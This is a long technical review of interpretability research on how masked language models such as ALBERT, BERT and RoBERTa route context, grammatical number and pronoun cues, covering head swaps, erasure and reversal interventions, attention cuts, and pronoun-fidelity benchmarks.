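In the example sentence, head 8 also contributes when the verb's number is the only cue. In the context-only version, swapping the head's output disturbs the prediction when done at the comma around layer 8 or at the mask a few layers later. Much of the effect in the middle layers comes from the head's value at "successful". In the syntax-only version, head 8 mainly moves information from the verb to the mask without passing it through the comma.

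So head 8 may carry whatever information distinguishes the two candidates, from whichever word has it, and doesn't seem to specialise in situations or in grammar. If so, the two cues differ more in where the heads send the information than in which heads they use.

Yamakoshi and colleagues then sorted the effects of all the active heads by layer and position. They marked each combination as significant only in the context-only condition, only in the syntax-only condition, or in both. Many heads had effects only in the context-only condition, especially in earlier layers and at words other than the candidates and the mask. Several had effects only in the syntax-only condition, mostly at the mask. Yamakoshi and colleagues describe this pattern as "highly exploratory" and conclude that the two circuits are at least partly distinct.

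### Why "partly distinct" is the most this supports

A head that is significant in only one condition may have nearly the same effect in both. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, points out that such a difference need not itself be statistically significant. Suppose a head has a $t$ value of 5.8 in the context-only condition and 4.8 in the syntax-only condition. The sorting uses a corrected threshold of 0.5%, which corresponds to a $t$ value of about 5.4 with 3,840 tests, so this head would count as specific to context. But if the two effects are independent and have equal standard errors, the $t$ value for the difference between them is only

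$$\frac{5.8 - 4.8}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.7$$

In *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics*, Weiner, Obermayer and Beule (2022) show that this kind of sorting can be misleading. They took data on gene activity in people with and without COVID-19, split the people at random into two groups, and looked in each for genes that respond to the infection. They found 563 genes in one group and 410 in the other, but only 132 in both. Hundreds of genes therefore looked specific to one group, although the groups differed only by chance. When they tested directly for a difference between the groups, they found no gene that differed significantly.

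In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) recommend a direct test for comparisons like this one. Both conditions use the same 58 pairs, so an experimenter could subtract a head's syntax-only effect from its context-only effect in each pair and test whether the average difference is zero. First dividing each effect by the full effect in its condition would account for one cue being stronger than the other.

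The layer-wise swaps are better evidence that the routes differ. The late differences between the candidates and the mask are significant in both conditions and go in opposite directions, so the evidence doesn't depend on comparing a significant result with a non-significant one. However, the verb's position next to the mask could still explain these differences.

### Heads that back each other up

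Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy and joint action complicate swaps of single heads as well as swaps at single positions. Suppose heads A and B carry the whole difference between "successful" and "available" to the mask, and the logarithm of the ratio of Paul's probability to George's is 2 if both heads carry "successful" and 0 if both carry "available". The table shows how far this value falls when an experimenter starts from the "successful" sentence and swaps in head outputs from the "available" sentence. The names in brackets come from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

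| How the heads combine | Swap A | Swap B | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head with "successful" is enough to favour Paul (OR) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both heads must carry "successful" to favour Paul (AND) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each head contributes half (ADDER) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the OR case, where either head is enough, neither seems to matter, although together they determine the answer. In the AND case, where both heads are needed, each seems responsible for the whole effect, so adding their effects gives 4 instead of 2.

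Swapping in the other direction reverses this. In the "available" sentence, bringing in "successful" through one head is enough in the OR case and has no effect in the AND case. Yamakoshi and colleagues average the two directions, which gives each head an effect of 1 in every row. With only two heads, their method therefore doesn't miss a head or overcount the total, but it also doesn't distinguish the three cases.

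The same problem occurs with three heads. If the answer follows the majority, swapping any one head changes nothing in either direction, so all three look irrelevant. If any one of the three is enough to favour Paul, each has an average effect of 1, and these sum to 3 although the full effect is 2. Reporting the two directions separately would help in the second case, but the first requires swapping several heads at once.

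ALBERT may be especially prone to redundancy because its layers share weights. If a swap removes what head 8 contributes at layer 8, head 8 may still contribute much the same information at layer 9. Swapping head 8 in all layers at once would test for this.

Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped the outputs of all heads together at a given position, in every layer from the first up to a chosen one. This largely reproduced the results of swapping the running vector, as it had to, because only heads move information between positions. The experiment doesn't show which combination of heads is necessary.

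### The check on RoBERTa-large

Yamakoshi and colleagues examined individual heads in only one other model, RoBERTa-large, so they report no corresponding path for BERT. They chose RoBERTa-large because its layer-wise results resembled ALBERT's and because, they said, it did best among the models outside the ALBERT family. It had the best weak score of those models, but not the best strict score. They present the analysis as a test of robustness, with one example sentence and averages over sentences for each kind of position.

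RoBERTa-large doesn't share weights between layers, so Yamakoshi and colleagues picked the head with the highest $t$ value at each layer instead of following one head through the network. For the averages, they picked heads separately for each kind of position and each component.

This makes the effects look larger than they are. Even if none of the 16 heads in a layer had any effect, the best of them would have an average $t$ value of about 1.8. Makin and Orban de Xivry use the term circular analysis for using the same data to choose what to measure and to measure it. Splitting the sentences in half would avoid the problem, but RoBERTa-large resolves only 25 context-only pairs, which would leave few in each half.

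The highest-scoring head can also differ between layers and positions. The check can therefore support the claim that information flows in a broadly similar way in RoBERTa-large, but it doesn't identify counterparts to ALBERT's heads 8, 45 and 60.

### Would another experiment find the same heads?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how stable circuits are, mostly in decoder-only models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeatedly drew new samples from the same set of sentences and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest 80% as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Part of the variation comes from fast approximations that Yamakoshi and colleagues don't use. But effects computed exactly in GPT-2 small also varied between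 inputs, typically by about half their average size.

One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, changing the search method affected the agreement circuit less than the circuit for identifying who receives something in a story. But the agreement circuits on their own failed to reproduce the full model's answer about three quarters of the time, so they were poor explanations.

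Other studies find much more stability. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, using three random seeds and different subsets of sentences, and the circuits overlapped by 80% to 100% by the same measure. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reached 97% in image models with a method designed for stability, although those runs used the same image classes and differed only in their random choices. Instability therefore depends at least partly on the task and the method. For ALBERT, one could easily resample the 58 pairs many times and count how often each of the 23 heads remains significant.

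That would still describe only one trained model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times from different random starting points and looked for matching heads. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.7 in layer 5. The running vectors were more stable than the heads. If ALBERT behaves the same way, a retrained ALBERT-xxlarge would be more likely to reproduce the layer-wise results than the path through particular heads. This comparison is uncertain because ALBERT's middle layers don't have separate heads.

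A stable circuit may also contribute to many tasks besides the one used to find it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five decoder-only models. With one search method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks. Removing components that belonged to just one of two circuits usually harmed other tasks about as much as their own. Much of the overlap came from feed-forward blocks, so heads alone may be more specialised. Still, a head that is active for the context word but not for the verb's number may also be active for many things unrelated to situations, and two conditions are too few to tell.

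There may be no single correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true, they found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible accounts of what a circuit's parts did. ALBERT-xxlarge is far too large for such a search, so nobody knows how many other sets of heads would explain its answers equally well.

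## How BERT passes number information in subject–verb agreement

In ALBERT-xxlarge, information from the context word reaches the mask partly through other words, while the verb's number reaches it by a much shorter route. The longer route is evidence for a situation model only if agreement information doesn't normally take a long route too. Most research on agreement in BERT masks the verb instead. In "The boy that holds the keys ____ to the movies", for example, the test is whether BERT gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". Studies of BERT-base suggest that number information often reaches the mask through other words in such sentences.

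### Erasing number from a vector

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used sentences from Wikipedia to find out where BERT-base keeps number information and which of it affects the answer. They first trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from a word's running vector $r$ whether the word is singular or plural. The probe learns a direction $\theta$ along which singular and plural words differ. Subtracting the part of $r$ that lies along $\theta$ leaves a vector from which this probe can't read the number:

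$$r' = r - \frac{\theta^\top r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

A new probe may still find number along another direction, so they repeated the procedure until probes failed. Depending on the layer, this took 17 to 70 directions out of 768 for nouns and 1 to 44 for the mask. They then let BERT finish its computation with the altered vector. The table shows how many percentage points agreement accuracy fell, where layer 0 means the input vectors.

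| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number erased at the subject | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number erased at the mask | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point in later layers, so the losses come from removing grammatical number information rather than from general damage.

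At layer 8, erasing number at only the subject or only the mask lowers performance by 4 points or less. Either other words carry the information by then, or the subject and the mask both have it and one can make up for the other. The mask does contain it, since a probe can read the missing verb's number there almost perfectly by layer 7. But erasing it at the mask does no harm before layer 9, probably because later layers bring it in again from elsewhere.

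BERT-base also encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. In the first six layers, the probe's direction for nouns is roughly opposite to its direction for verbs, and in later layers the two are mostly at right angles. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words may cause some of this, since "hit" is singular as a noun and plural as a verb. Erasing the verb directions at the subject had no effect on agreement, and erasing the noun directions at the mask had little effect. So BERT-base converts the subject's number into a different encoding between the subject and the mask, rather than simply copying it.

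Erasing a property by repeated probing can also remove much other information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used this method to remove three kinds of grammatical information from BERT, such as parts of speech, which took between 240 and 779 projections. For two of the three, the same number of random projections damaged word prediction even more. Mean projection and LEACE, two newer methods that compute which directions to remove without repeated probing, removed the target information with much less harm. The problem is less serious for number, which has only two values and required removing far fewer directions, and Lasri and colleagues' random control showed no comparable damage.

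However, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of directions can change from one to two under a change of coordinates that preserves all the information. The count therefore doesn't measure how widely BERT spreads information about grammatical number.

### Cutting attention to the subject

Lasri and colleagues studied how number information reaches the mask in BERT-base by setting some of the model's attention weights to zero. In one version, only the mask stops attending to the subject, so number information can still reach it through another word. In the other, every position stops attending to the subject.

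Cutting attention in a single layer has almost no effect, whether for the mask alone or for every position. Over several layers, cutting only the mask's attention causes a drop of about 10 points, and cutting it in layers 6 to 10 alone causes nearly all of that drop. Cutting every position's attention causes a drop of up to 40 points, and the drop is largest when the cut covers layers 2 to 8. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number information moves from the subject to the verb between layers 3 and 8, and that most of it passes through other words.

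The experiment shows that BERT-base can get most of the number information through other words when the mask can't attend directly to the subject. The model may rely on those words less when the direct link is intact. Letting only the mask attend to the subject would help test this. If accuracy still fell by about 30 points, the other words would be necessary.

Cutting every position's attention to the subject is also crude, because it blocks all information about the subject, not just its number, from the rest of the sentence. Erasing the subject's number lowers the score by at most 32 points, so some of the 40-point drop from cutting attention probably comes from losing other information. Cutting attention to a different noun in the same way would show how much.

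Cutting attention over several layers does less damage when the subject and the verb are farther apart. This is another reason to take the distance confound in the syntax-only condition seriously.

### Reversing number

If erasing number makes BERT guess, reversing it should make BERT choose the wrong verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this in BERT-base. They used the same kind of repeated probing to find $k$ number directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$, each of length one and at right angles to the others. They then changed a vector $h$ as follows:

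$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j, \qquad \lambda_j = h \cdot b_j$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is how far $h$ extends along the direction $b_j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For example, in two dimensions, with a single number direction $b = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $h = (2,\ 1)$, $\lambda = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$.

| $\alpha$ | New vector | Coordinate along $b$ | Coordinate at right angles to $b$ |
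|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 1 |
| 5 | (−4, −7) | −8 | 1 |

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 erases number, and setting it to 2 turns the vector into its mirror image. The parts of the vector at right angles to the number direction stay the same. Hao and Linzen focus on $\alpha = 5$ with eight directions, the setting that had the largest effect. It pushes the vector four times as far to the other side as $\alpha = 2$ does. Weaker settings had similar but smaller effects.

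The test sentences have a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire ____ happy", and BERT-base has to choose between "is" and "are". It was right 91.7% of the time before the intervention, and wrong 84.6% of the time after the vectors at every position in layer 8 were changed. If the change had merely damaged BERT, it would have been wrong about half the time, so this is strong evidence that BERT-base uses the directions changed by the intervention to choose the verb.

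When only the subject's vector was changed in layer 8, BERT-base was still right 57.5% of the time, so much of the number information is at other positions by that layer. In layers 10 to 12, changing the vector at any position along number directions learned from the subject had no effect. But changing vectors at layer 12 along directions learned from the verb's position reduced accuracy to 7.6%. This fits Lasri and colleagues' findings well: number information starts at the subject, ends up at the mask, and changes form on the way.

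Hao and Linzen got similar results with 25 versions of BERT-base that differ only in their random starting points. They also found that BERT was no worse at predicting words other than nouns and verbs when they changed those words' vectors along the number directions. Changing them along eight random directions instead increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, by a factor of 52.8.

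That factor is so large partly because the intervention is strong. Eight random directions out of 768 capture about a tenth of a vector's length ($\sqrt{8/768} \approx 0.10$), so $\alpha = 5$ shifts the vector by about half its length. The control shows that the number directions contain little that matters for other words, but not how random directions would affect the choice between "is" and "are".

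Reversing number in this way also assumes that the model encodes singular and plural symmetrically. Work on decoder-only models gives some reason to doubt this. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) split the vectors of Pythia-70M into many features and changed those that track number. Plural features influenced the verb more than singular ones did, and larger Gemma and Llama models gave similar results. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of that mark. If BERT-base does the same, reversing number should work better in one direction than in the other, and averaging the two directions would hide the difference.

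### When another word repeats the cue

In "The author that the teachers admire ____ happy", only "author" shows that the missing verb should be singular. In "The author that admires the teachers ____ happy", the verb "admires" shows it too. Hao and Linzen compared the two kinds of sentence in BERT-base. When only the subject carried the cue, changing its vector in any of layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. When the verb carried it too, the same change had no effect, and neither did changing the vectors of both words. They conclude that BERT spreads number information over more positions when a second word repeats the cue.

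A simpler explanation for why changing both words did nothing may be that the intervention left the number of "admires" intact. The number directions came from subjects, and Lasri and colleagues found that BERT-base encodes the number of verbs along different directions. At layer 0, this explanation is much more likely than spreading, because attention hasn't yet moved anything between positions. To test it, one could change "author" along the noun directions and "admires" along the verb directions. The layer 8 result is better evidence for spreading, since changing all positions there had a much larger effect than changing the subject alone.

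### Changing the clause instead of the number

To choose the right verb, BERT also has to identify which noun is the subject. In "The skater the officers love ____ happy", the missing verb comes after the relative clause, so it agrees with "skater", not "officers". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed BERT's vector at the mask so that it wrongly encoded the verb as being inside the clause. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, it should favour the verb that agrees with "officers".

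In BERT-base, changing the vector away from the correct analysis had the largest effect in layer 7, where it raised the probability of an error by 14 percentage points, from about 8%. The opposite change reduced errors by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement, and it reduced them by up to 16 points in sentences that BERT-base had originally got wrong. As predicted, neither change had a significant effect when both nouns had the same number. Changing the vector in random directions did not produce this pattern. The method also worked in the middle layers of BERT-large.

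Hao and Linzen present their much larger effect as an improvement on this result, but the two studies changed different things. Ravfogel and colleagues changed where the verb is in the sentence, not its number, and trained their probes on past-tense sentences so that the directions wouldn't pick up verb number. Both studies used eight directions and the same strength, since Ravfogel and colleagues' setting of 4 corresponds to $\alpha = 5$ in the formula above. The smaller effect is therefore compatible with BERT-base relying heavily on linear directions for number.

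Probes could find the clause boundary in every layer of BERT-base, but changing it had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. *Derivational Probing* (2025) also points to the middle layers. When BERT-base and BERT-large chose the right verb, the paper's probes linked the subject to the verb at around layer 5. When they chose the wrong verb, BERT-base often built the large-scale structure of the sentence too early, and BERT-large too late. This evidence is correlational, so the unusual timing may not have caused the errors.

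### A long route without a situation model

BERT-base doesn't need to represent a trip to the movies to choose "goes" after "boy". If number information still reaches the verb through other words, then an indirect route isn't by itself evidence of a situation model. In BERT-base, swapping vectors layer by layer revealed no such route for the context word of a Winograd pair, whereas agreement seems to have one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an indirect route indicated a situation model.

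This weakens part of the argument for a situation model in ALBERT-xxlarge. But the BERT agreement studies have no counterpart to the more specific finding that the context word affects the mask through the candidates' vectors.

The comparison with the syntax-only condition has an important limit, because that condition shows the verb and hides the noun. In the BERT studies, BERT has to find the subject, sometimes past other nouns and a whole clause, whereas in the syntax-only condition the mask only needs information about whether the next word is "wasn't" or "weren't". This difference between the tasks could itself make number information take a longer route in one than in the other.

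Applying Lasri and colleagues' attention cuts to the syntax-only pairs would make the comparison fairer, and BERT-base resolves enough of these pairs for the test. One cut would stop only the mask from attending to the verb, and the other would stop every position from doing so. If the first cut impaired agreement nearly as much as the second, then in BERT-base too, number information would pass mostly directly from the verb to the mask when the cue is close by.

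Results from other models suggest that the route depends on the network as well as on the sentence. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer on artificial sentences in which only the subject shows the verb's number. Cutting only the second-layer attention link from the verb's position to the subject reduced accuracy by about 50 points in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer carried some of the information, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers cut the link in both layers. So a direct route is enough for agreement, at least in a network with few other routes.

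The path that carries number information can also change during training while accuracy stays much the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed the decoder-only model pythia-1b through training with phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The model had learned agreement within the first 2% of training, when two attention heads carried the number information. By the end, a different head and 18 neurons accounted for the main path. Accuracy was 99.0% early on and 94.8% at the end. If training can replace one path with another without improving accuracy, the path a model uses tells us little about what it represents.

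### Whether probes predict behaviour

All the studies of BERT's number information start with probes but then change the vectors, which is a necessary step. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the vectors of 32 models. These were 21 decoder-only models, seven encoders (including RoBERTa but not BERT or ALBERT), and four T5 models, which combine an encoder with a decoder. They then measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one.

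Models whose probes worked better weren't reliably better at telling the sentences apart, and for subject–verb agreement there was no significant relationship. Looking only at whether the probe had found the link between the subject and the verb didn't help much. In three of four difficult test sets (two on agreement and two on another construction), the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of sentences for most models, which is close to the 50% rate at which two unrelated coin tosses match.

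The only significant relationship was for agreement between a word like "herself" and the noun it refers to. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this one, because a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted performance on one grammatical test. These results don't undermine the interventions on BERT, which directly measure effects on the model's answer.

### Do different constructions share a mechanism?

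Findings about subject–verb agreement may not apply to pronouns, even though both involve agreement. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven decoder-only models. For each phenomenon, they picked the 1% of numbers in the running vectors that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then measured how much these sets overlapped. Agreement between subject and verb, between words like "this" and their nouns, and between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to shared 15% to 23% of these numbers with one another, but only 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement.

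Setting the selected values to zero reduced accuracy on the phenomenon being tested by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for a random 1%. As a control, the researchers randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences ungrammatical. The values they selected in two halves of this data overlapped by just 1%. The overlap between kinds of agreement is therefore real but partial. Decoder-only models seem to use some of the same mechanisms for verbs and for words like "herself".

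In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" although it comes before the verb. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) reports directions in decoder-only Pythia models that track such displaced words. A direction learned from one construction of this kind also worked in others, but it transferred much less to subject–verb agreement.

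In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) studied similar constructions in Pythia and Gemma 3, also decoder-only models, but looked for attention heads. Three heads in Pythia 1B stood out across the constructions. Amplifying their output also improved subject–verb agreement when another noun came between the subject and the verb. The two findings are compatible because a head can carry different kinds of information along the same path.

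### Controls for learned interventions

The directions in the study of displaced words came from training, which calls for extra controls. Where an ordinary swap replaces the whole vector $h$ with the partner sentence's $h'$, a learned intervention replaces only the coordinate along one direction $a$ of length one:

$$\tilde h = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot a\big)\, a$$

The researcher adjusts $a$ until the swap produces the partner sentence's answer as often as possible. This can isolate a single feature, but it may also produce a direction that changes the answer for an unrelated reason.

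Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used a random-label control in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They learned a direction from pairs such as "The man beside the car" and "The men beside the car", where the answers are "is" and "are". They tested it on the same phrases with the unrelated answers "dog" and "run", a choice that a direction for number shouldn't affect. In four decoder-only models, directions for verb number and for the gender of "he" and "she" transferred significantly better to other languages than to the random labels.

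A direction can pass this test and still depend on the words in its training sentences, so Kumon and Yanaka tested learned directions on sentences with entirely new vocabulary. The directions mostly failed, while ordinary swaps gave much the same results as before.

The swaps in ALBERT-xxlarge involved no training, so they don't need these controls. But a direct test for a situation model might well use a learned direction, such as one that encodes who made the call. That direction would have to leave unrelated answers unchanged and still work for new names and verbs other than "call".

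## Pronoun choice when context, recency and stereotype disagree

Yamakoshi and colleagues never made the verb's number conflict with the context word, so their results can't show which cue has more influence when the two disagree. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which other cues disagree. An item modelled on those in the test reads: "The accountant was full because her lunch had been enormous. The taxpayer was tired because their day had started at five. The accountant was asked about ____ charges for preparing tax returns."

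| Answer | Why a model might give it |
|---|---|
| her | the text used this pronoun for the accountant |
| their | it is the most recent pronoun, but it belongs to the taxpayer |
| his | models tend to choose it when they see only the last sentence |

The right answer is "her". Wrong answers are as informative as right ones because the two likely mistakes have different causes. If a model predicts "their", the sentence about the taxpayer interfered, and if it predicts "his", it gave the pronoun it would predict without any context.

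Gautam and colleagues call this task pronoun fidelity. It is almost the reverse of a Winograd pair, where the text supplies the pronoun and the reader has to infer who it refers to using knowledge the text doesn't state. In pronoun fidelity, the last sentence names the accountant, and the model needs no knowledge of the world because it only has to repeat a pronoun the text has already used for her.

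The model has to distinguish two people, as any situation model would. Failure is therefore evidence that the model does not reliably represent the people in the text. Success is weaker evidence that it does, because a model could match the two occurrences of "accountant" and copy the pronoun that follows the first.

### Masked models with and without distractors

Gautam and colleagues' dataset, RUFF, contains over five million items about 60 occupations. It uses the pronouns "he", "she", singular "they" and the newly coined "xe" (a neopronoun). Between the introduction and the last sentence there are up to five distractors, which are sentences about another person who takes a different pronoun. Two people who filled in 600 items were right 99.8% of the time.

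The researchers tested 37 models, nine of them masked. Without distractors, RoBERTa-base chose the correct pronoun of the four in 86% of items. OPT, a family of decoder-only models, scored 55% at about the same size and 83% at 66 billion parameters, more than 500 times the size of RoBERTa-base. MosaicBERT, a BERT variant trained on much more text, did best with 95%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family, except in the ALBERT family. Larger ALBERT models do much better on Winograd pairs, so the two tasks seem to require different abilities.

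BERT-large reused "xe" correctly in 78% of cases but singular "they" in only 60%, which is odd because "xe" is the rarer word. Number agreement might explain the difference. If BERT-large treats "they" as plural, a singular antecedent such as "the accountant" would make it less likely to predict "they". Gautam and colleagues leave the question open.

A single distractor lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points across models. Decoder-only models kept getting worse with more distractors, while masked models did worst with one and then partly recovered. With five distractors, MosaicBERT was right 87% of the time and Llama 2 70B was right 37% of the time.

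With more distractors, masked models' errors shifted from repeating the distractor's pronoun towards reverting to the answer they gave without context. In BERT-large, reverting was the most common type of error once there were two distractors. BERT-large was also less distractible than BERT-base, although in other families larger models were generally more distractible.

These error shares exclude items in which the distractor's pronoun is also the model's context-free answer, because an error there could have either cause. Without context, every model favoured a form of "he", so the excluded items are mostly those with "he" in the distractor. These distractors are probably the most likely to cause errors, so distraction may be more common than the shares suggest.

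### Do masked models recover by keeping track of people?

Gautam and colleagues point out that the first pronoun in the text is always the right answer in their data. A model that always copied it would score 100% with any number of distractors, so copying can't by itself explain why accuracy drops at one distractor. It could explain why accuracy then recovers, though, if both the first pronoun and the most recent one influence the model's choice and the influence of the most recent one weakens as distractors accumulate.

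The distractors also change in form. The first names the taxpayer, but later ones contain only a pronoun, as in "Their sleep had been fitful", so an item with five distractors still has only two people in it. With one distractor, the sentence just before the gap has the same form as the introduction, a person followed by a pronoun. With more distractors, that sentence is farther from the gap. Masked models might recover because the sentences nearest the gap no longer look like an introduction.

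Changing the order of the sentences would separate these explanations:

| Order of sentences before the gap | First pronoun | Most recent pronoun | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant, taxpayer (as in RUFF) | her | their | her |
| taxpayer, accountant | their | her | her |
| taxpayer, accountant, taxpayer | their | their | her |

Only the last order rules out both positional shortcuts. If MosaicBERT still chose "her" in that order, it would have to be using the link between the accountant and her pronoun. Gautam and colleagues note that their templates allow other orders, but they tested only the first order.

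The scoring method may also produce some of the recovery. "Xe" often splits into two tokens, so the researchers didn't use a single mask. They filled the gap with each pronoun in turn, hid every token $w_t$ of the resulting text $w$ one at a time, and added up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(w) = \sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_{\setminus t})$$

Here $w_{\setminus t}$ is the text without token $t$. The sum includes both the model's preference at the gap and how well the filled-in pronoun helps the model predict the other pronouns. Suppose five distractors all use "their". Each "their" is easy to predict from the other four, so putting a sixth in the gap adds little. The accountant's "her" occurs only once, so a second "her" in the gap could make the first much easier to predict. With a single distractor, "their" also occurs only once, so a copy in the gap helps it as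 much as it helps "her". The score could therefore shift towards "her" as the number of distractors grows, even if the preference at the gap stayed the same.

Decoder-only models can't benefit in this way, since they predict the earlier pronouns before they reach the gap. Because "he", "she" and "they" are single tokens, this would be easy to check by scoring only the gap.

### German, where the noun already gives the answer

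English grammar allows either "her" or "his" for an accountant. German marks gender on the article and usually on the noun as well, so a female vet is "die Tierärztin" and a male one "der Tierarzt". *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) uses this marking to build a German counterpart to RUFF with over seven million items. The sentence with the missing pronoun names the vet again, so a model can find the right pronoun from agreement within that sentence alone.

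The tests covered four masked models and three decoder-only ones. Given only the last sentence, the models chose "er" (he) for masculine nouns and "sie" (she) for feminine ones almost perfectly. They almost never chose the neopronouns "xier" and "en" for gender-neutral nouns unless an introduction had already used those pronouns.

Distractors still lowered accuracy substantially. Over all items with an introduction and zero to five distractors, accuracy averaged 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie". If it was close to 100% without distractors, as the agreement results suggest, it must have averaged only about 56% to 60% with one to five. Most errors repeated the distractor's pronoun. In GBERT-base, a German version of BERT, these repetitions made up 86% of errors with one distractor and 95% with two.

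So these models encode which pronoun agrees with "Tierärztin" but often predict another one. Agreement is one cue among several, and a pronoun from a nearby sentence can outweigh it even though the agreeing noun is in the same sentence as the gap. This limits what the high syntax-only scores of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT can show. Nothing in that condition competes with the verb's number, so a score near 100% shows that the models respond to it but not how strongly.

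Mewes and colleagues think that gender marking makes masked models more robust in German than in English. Their evidence is that, in German, the share of errors due to distraction peaks at two distractors rather than one. The pattern is clear in GBERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa, slight in GBERT-large and absent in multilingual BERT. This share also doesn't measure how often the models make errors, and the English and German results come from different models. Testing multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa on both datasets would be a fairer comparison.

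The German study scores masked models in much the same way as the English one, and Mewes and colleagues list the scoring method among the likely reasons masked and decoder-only models behave differently.

Occupational stereotypes had little effect in German. The occupations for which a model wrongly favored one gender varied by grammatical case, with no significant correlation between cases. If a model consistently associated hairdressers with women, that association should have affected "him" and "her" as well as "he" and "she".

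### Looking for the cues inside decoder-only models

These results describe behaviour, but in 2026 interpretability researchers looked for the cues inside ten instruction-tuned decoder-only models from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families, using RUFF items with at most one distractor. They tested three mechanisms. Binding reuses the pronoun the text gave to the person in question, recency repeats the latest pronoun, and stereotype follows the model's choice of pronoun for the occupation without context.

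The models had to choose between "he", "she" and "they". If each of the three mechanisms favours a different pronoun, no pronoun is left over, so any change in the answer could be caused by another mechanism. The researchers therefore built a separate dataset for each pair of mechanisms: binding and recency, binding and stereotype, and recency and stereotype.

They then used distributed alignment search, a version of the interchange intervention that is trained to find the part of the running vector that carries one piece of information, in this case the pronoun that belongs to a technician. It swaps only that part rather than the whole vector.

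1. Take a base text that calls the technician "he" and a source text that calls the technician "she".
2. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. If only the technician's pronoun moves from the source to the base, the answer should change from "he" to "she".
3. Run the model on both texts and take the running vectors $h$ and $h'$ at the same layer, at the position where the model is about to answer.
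4. Rotate both vectors with a matrix $R$. This describes them along new axes without losing any information.
5. Copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the remaining layers finish.
6. Adjust $R$ and the choice of coordinates so that the predicted answer becomes more likely, and repeat with other pairs of texts.
7. Measure how often the prediction comes true on pairs that weren't part of the training.

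Steps 4 and 5 amount to

$$\tilde h = R^\top\big[(1-m)\odot Rh + m\odot Rh'\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $m$ is 1 for the coordinates that come from the source and 0 for the others. With a single copied coordinate, this is the same as the swap along one direction that researchers used for displaced words like "who". The version here, called boundless, also learns how many coordinates to copy. During training $m$ can take values between 0 and 1, and the procedure gradually pushes it towards one or the other.

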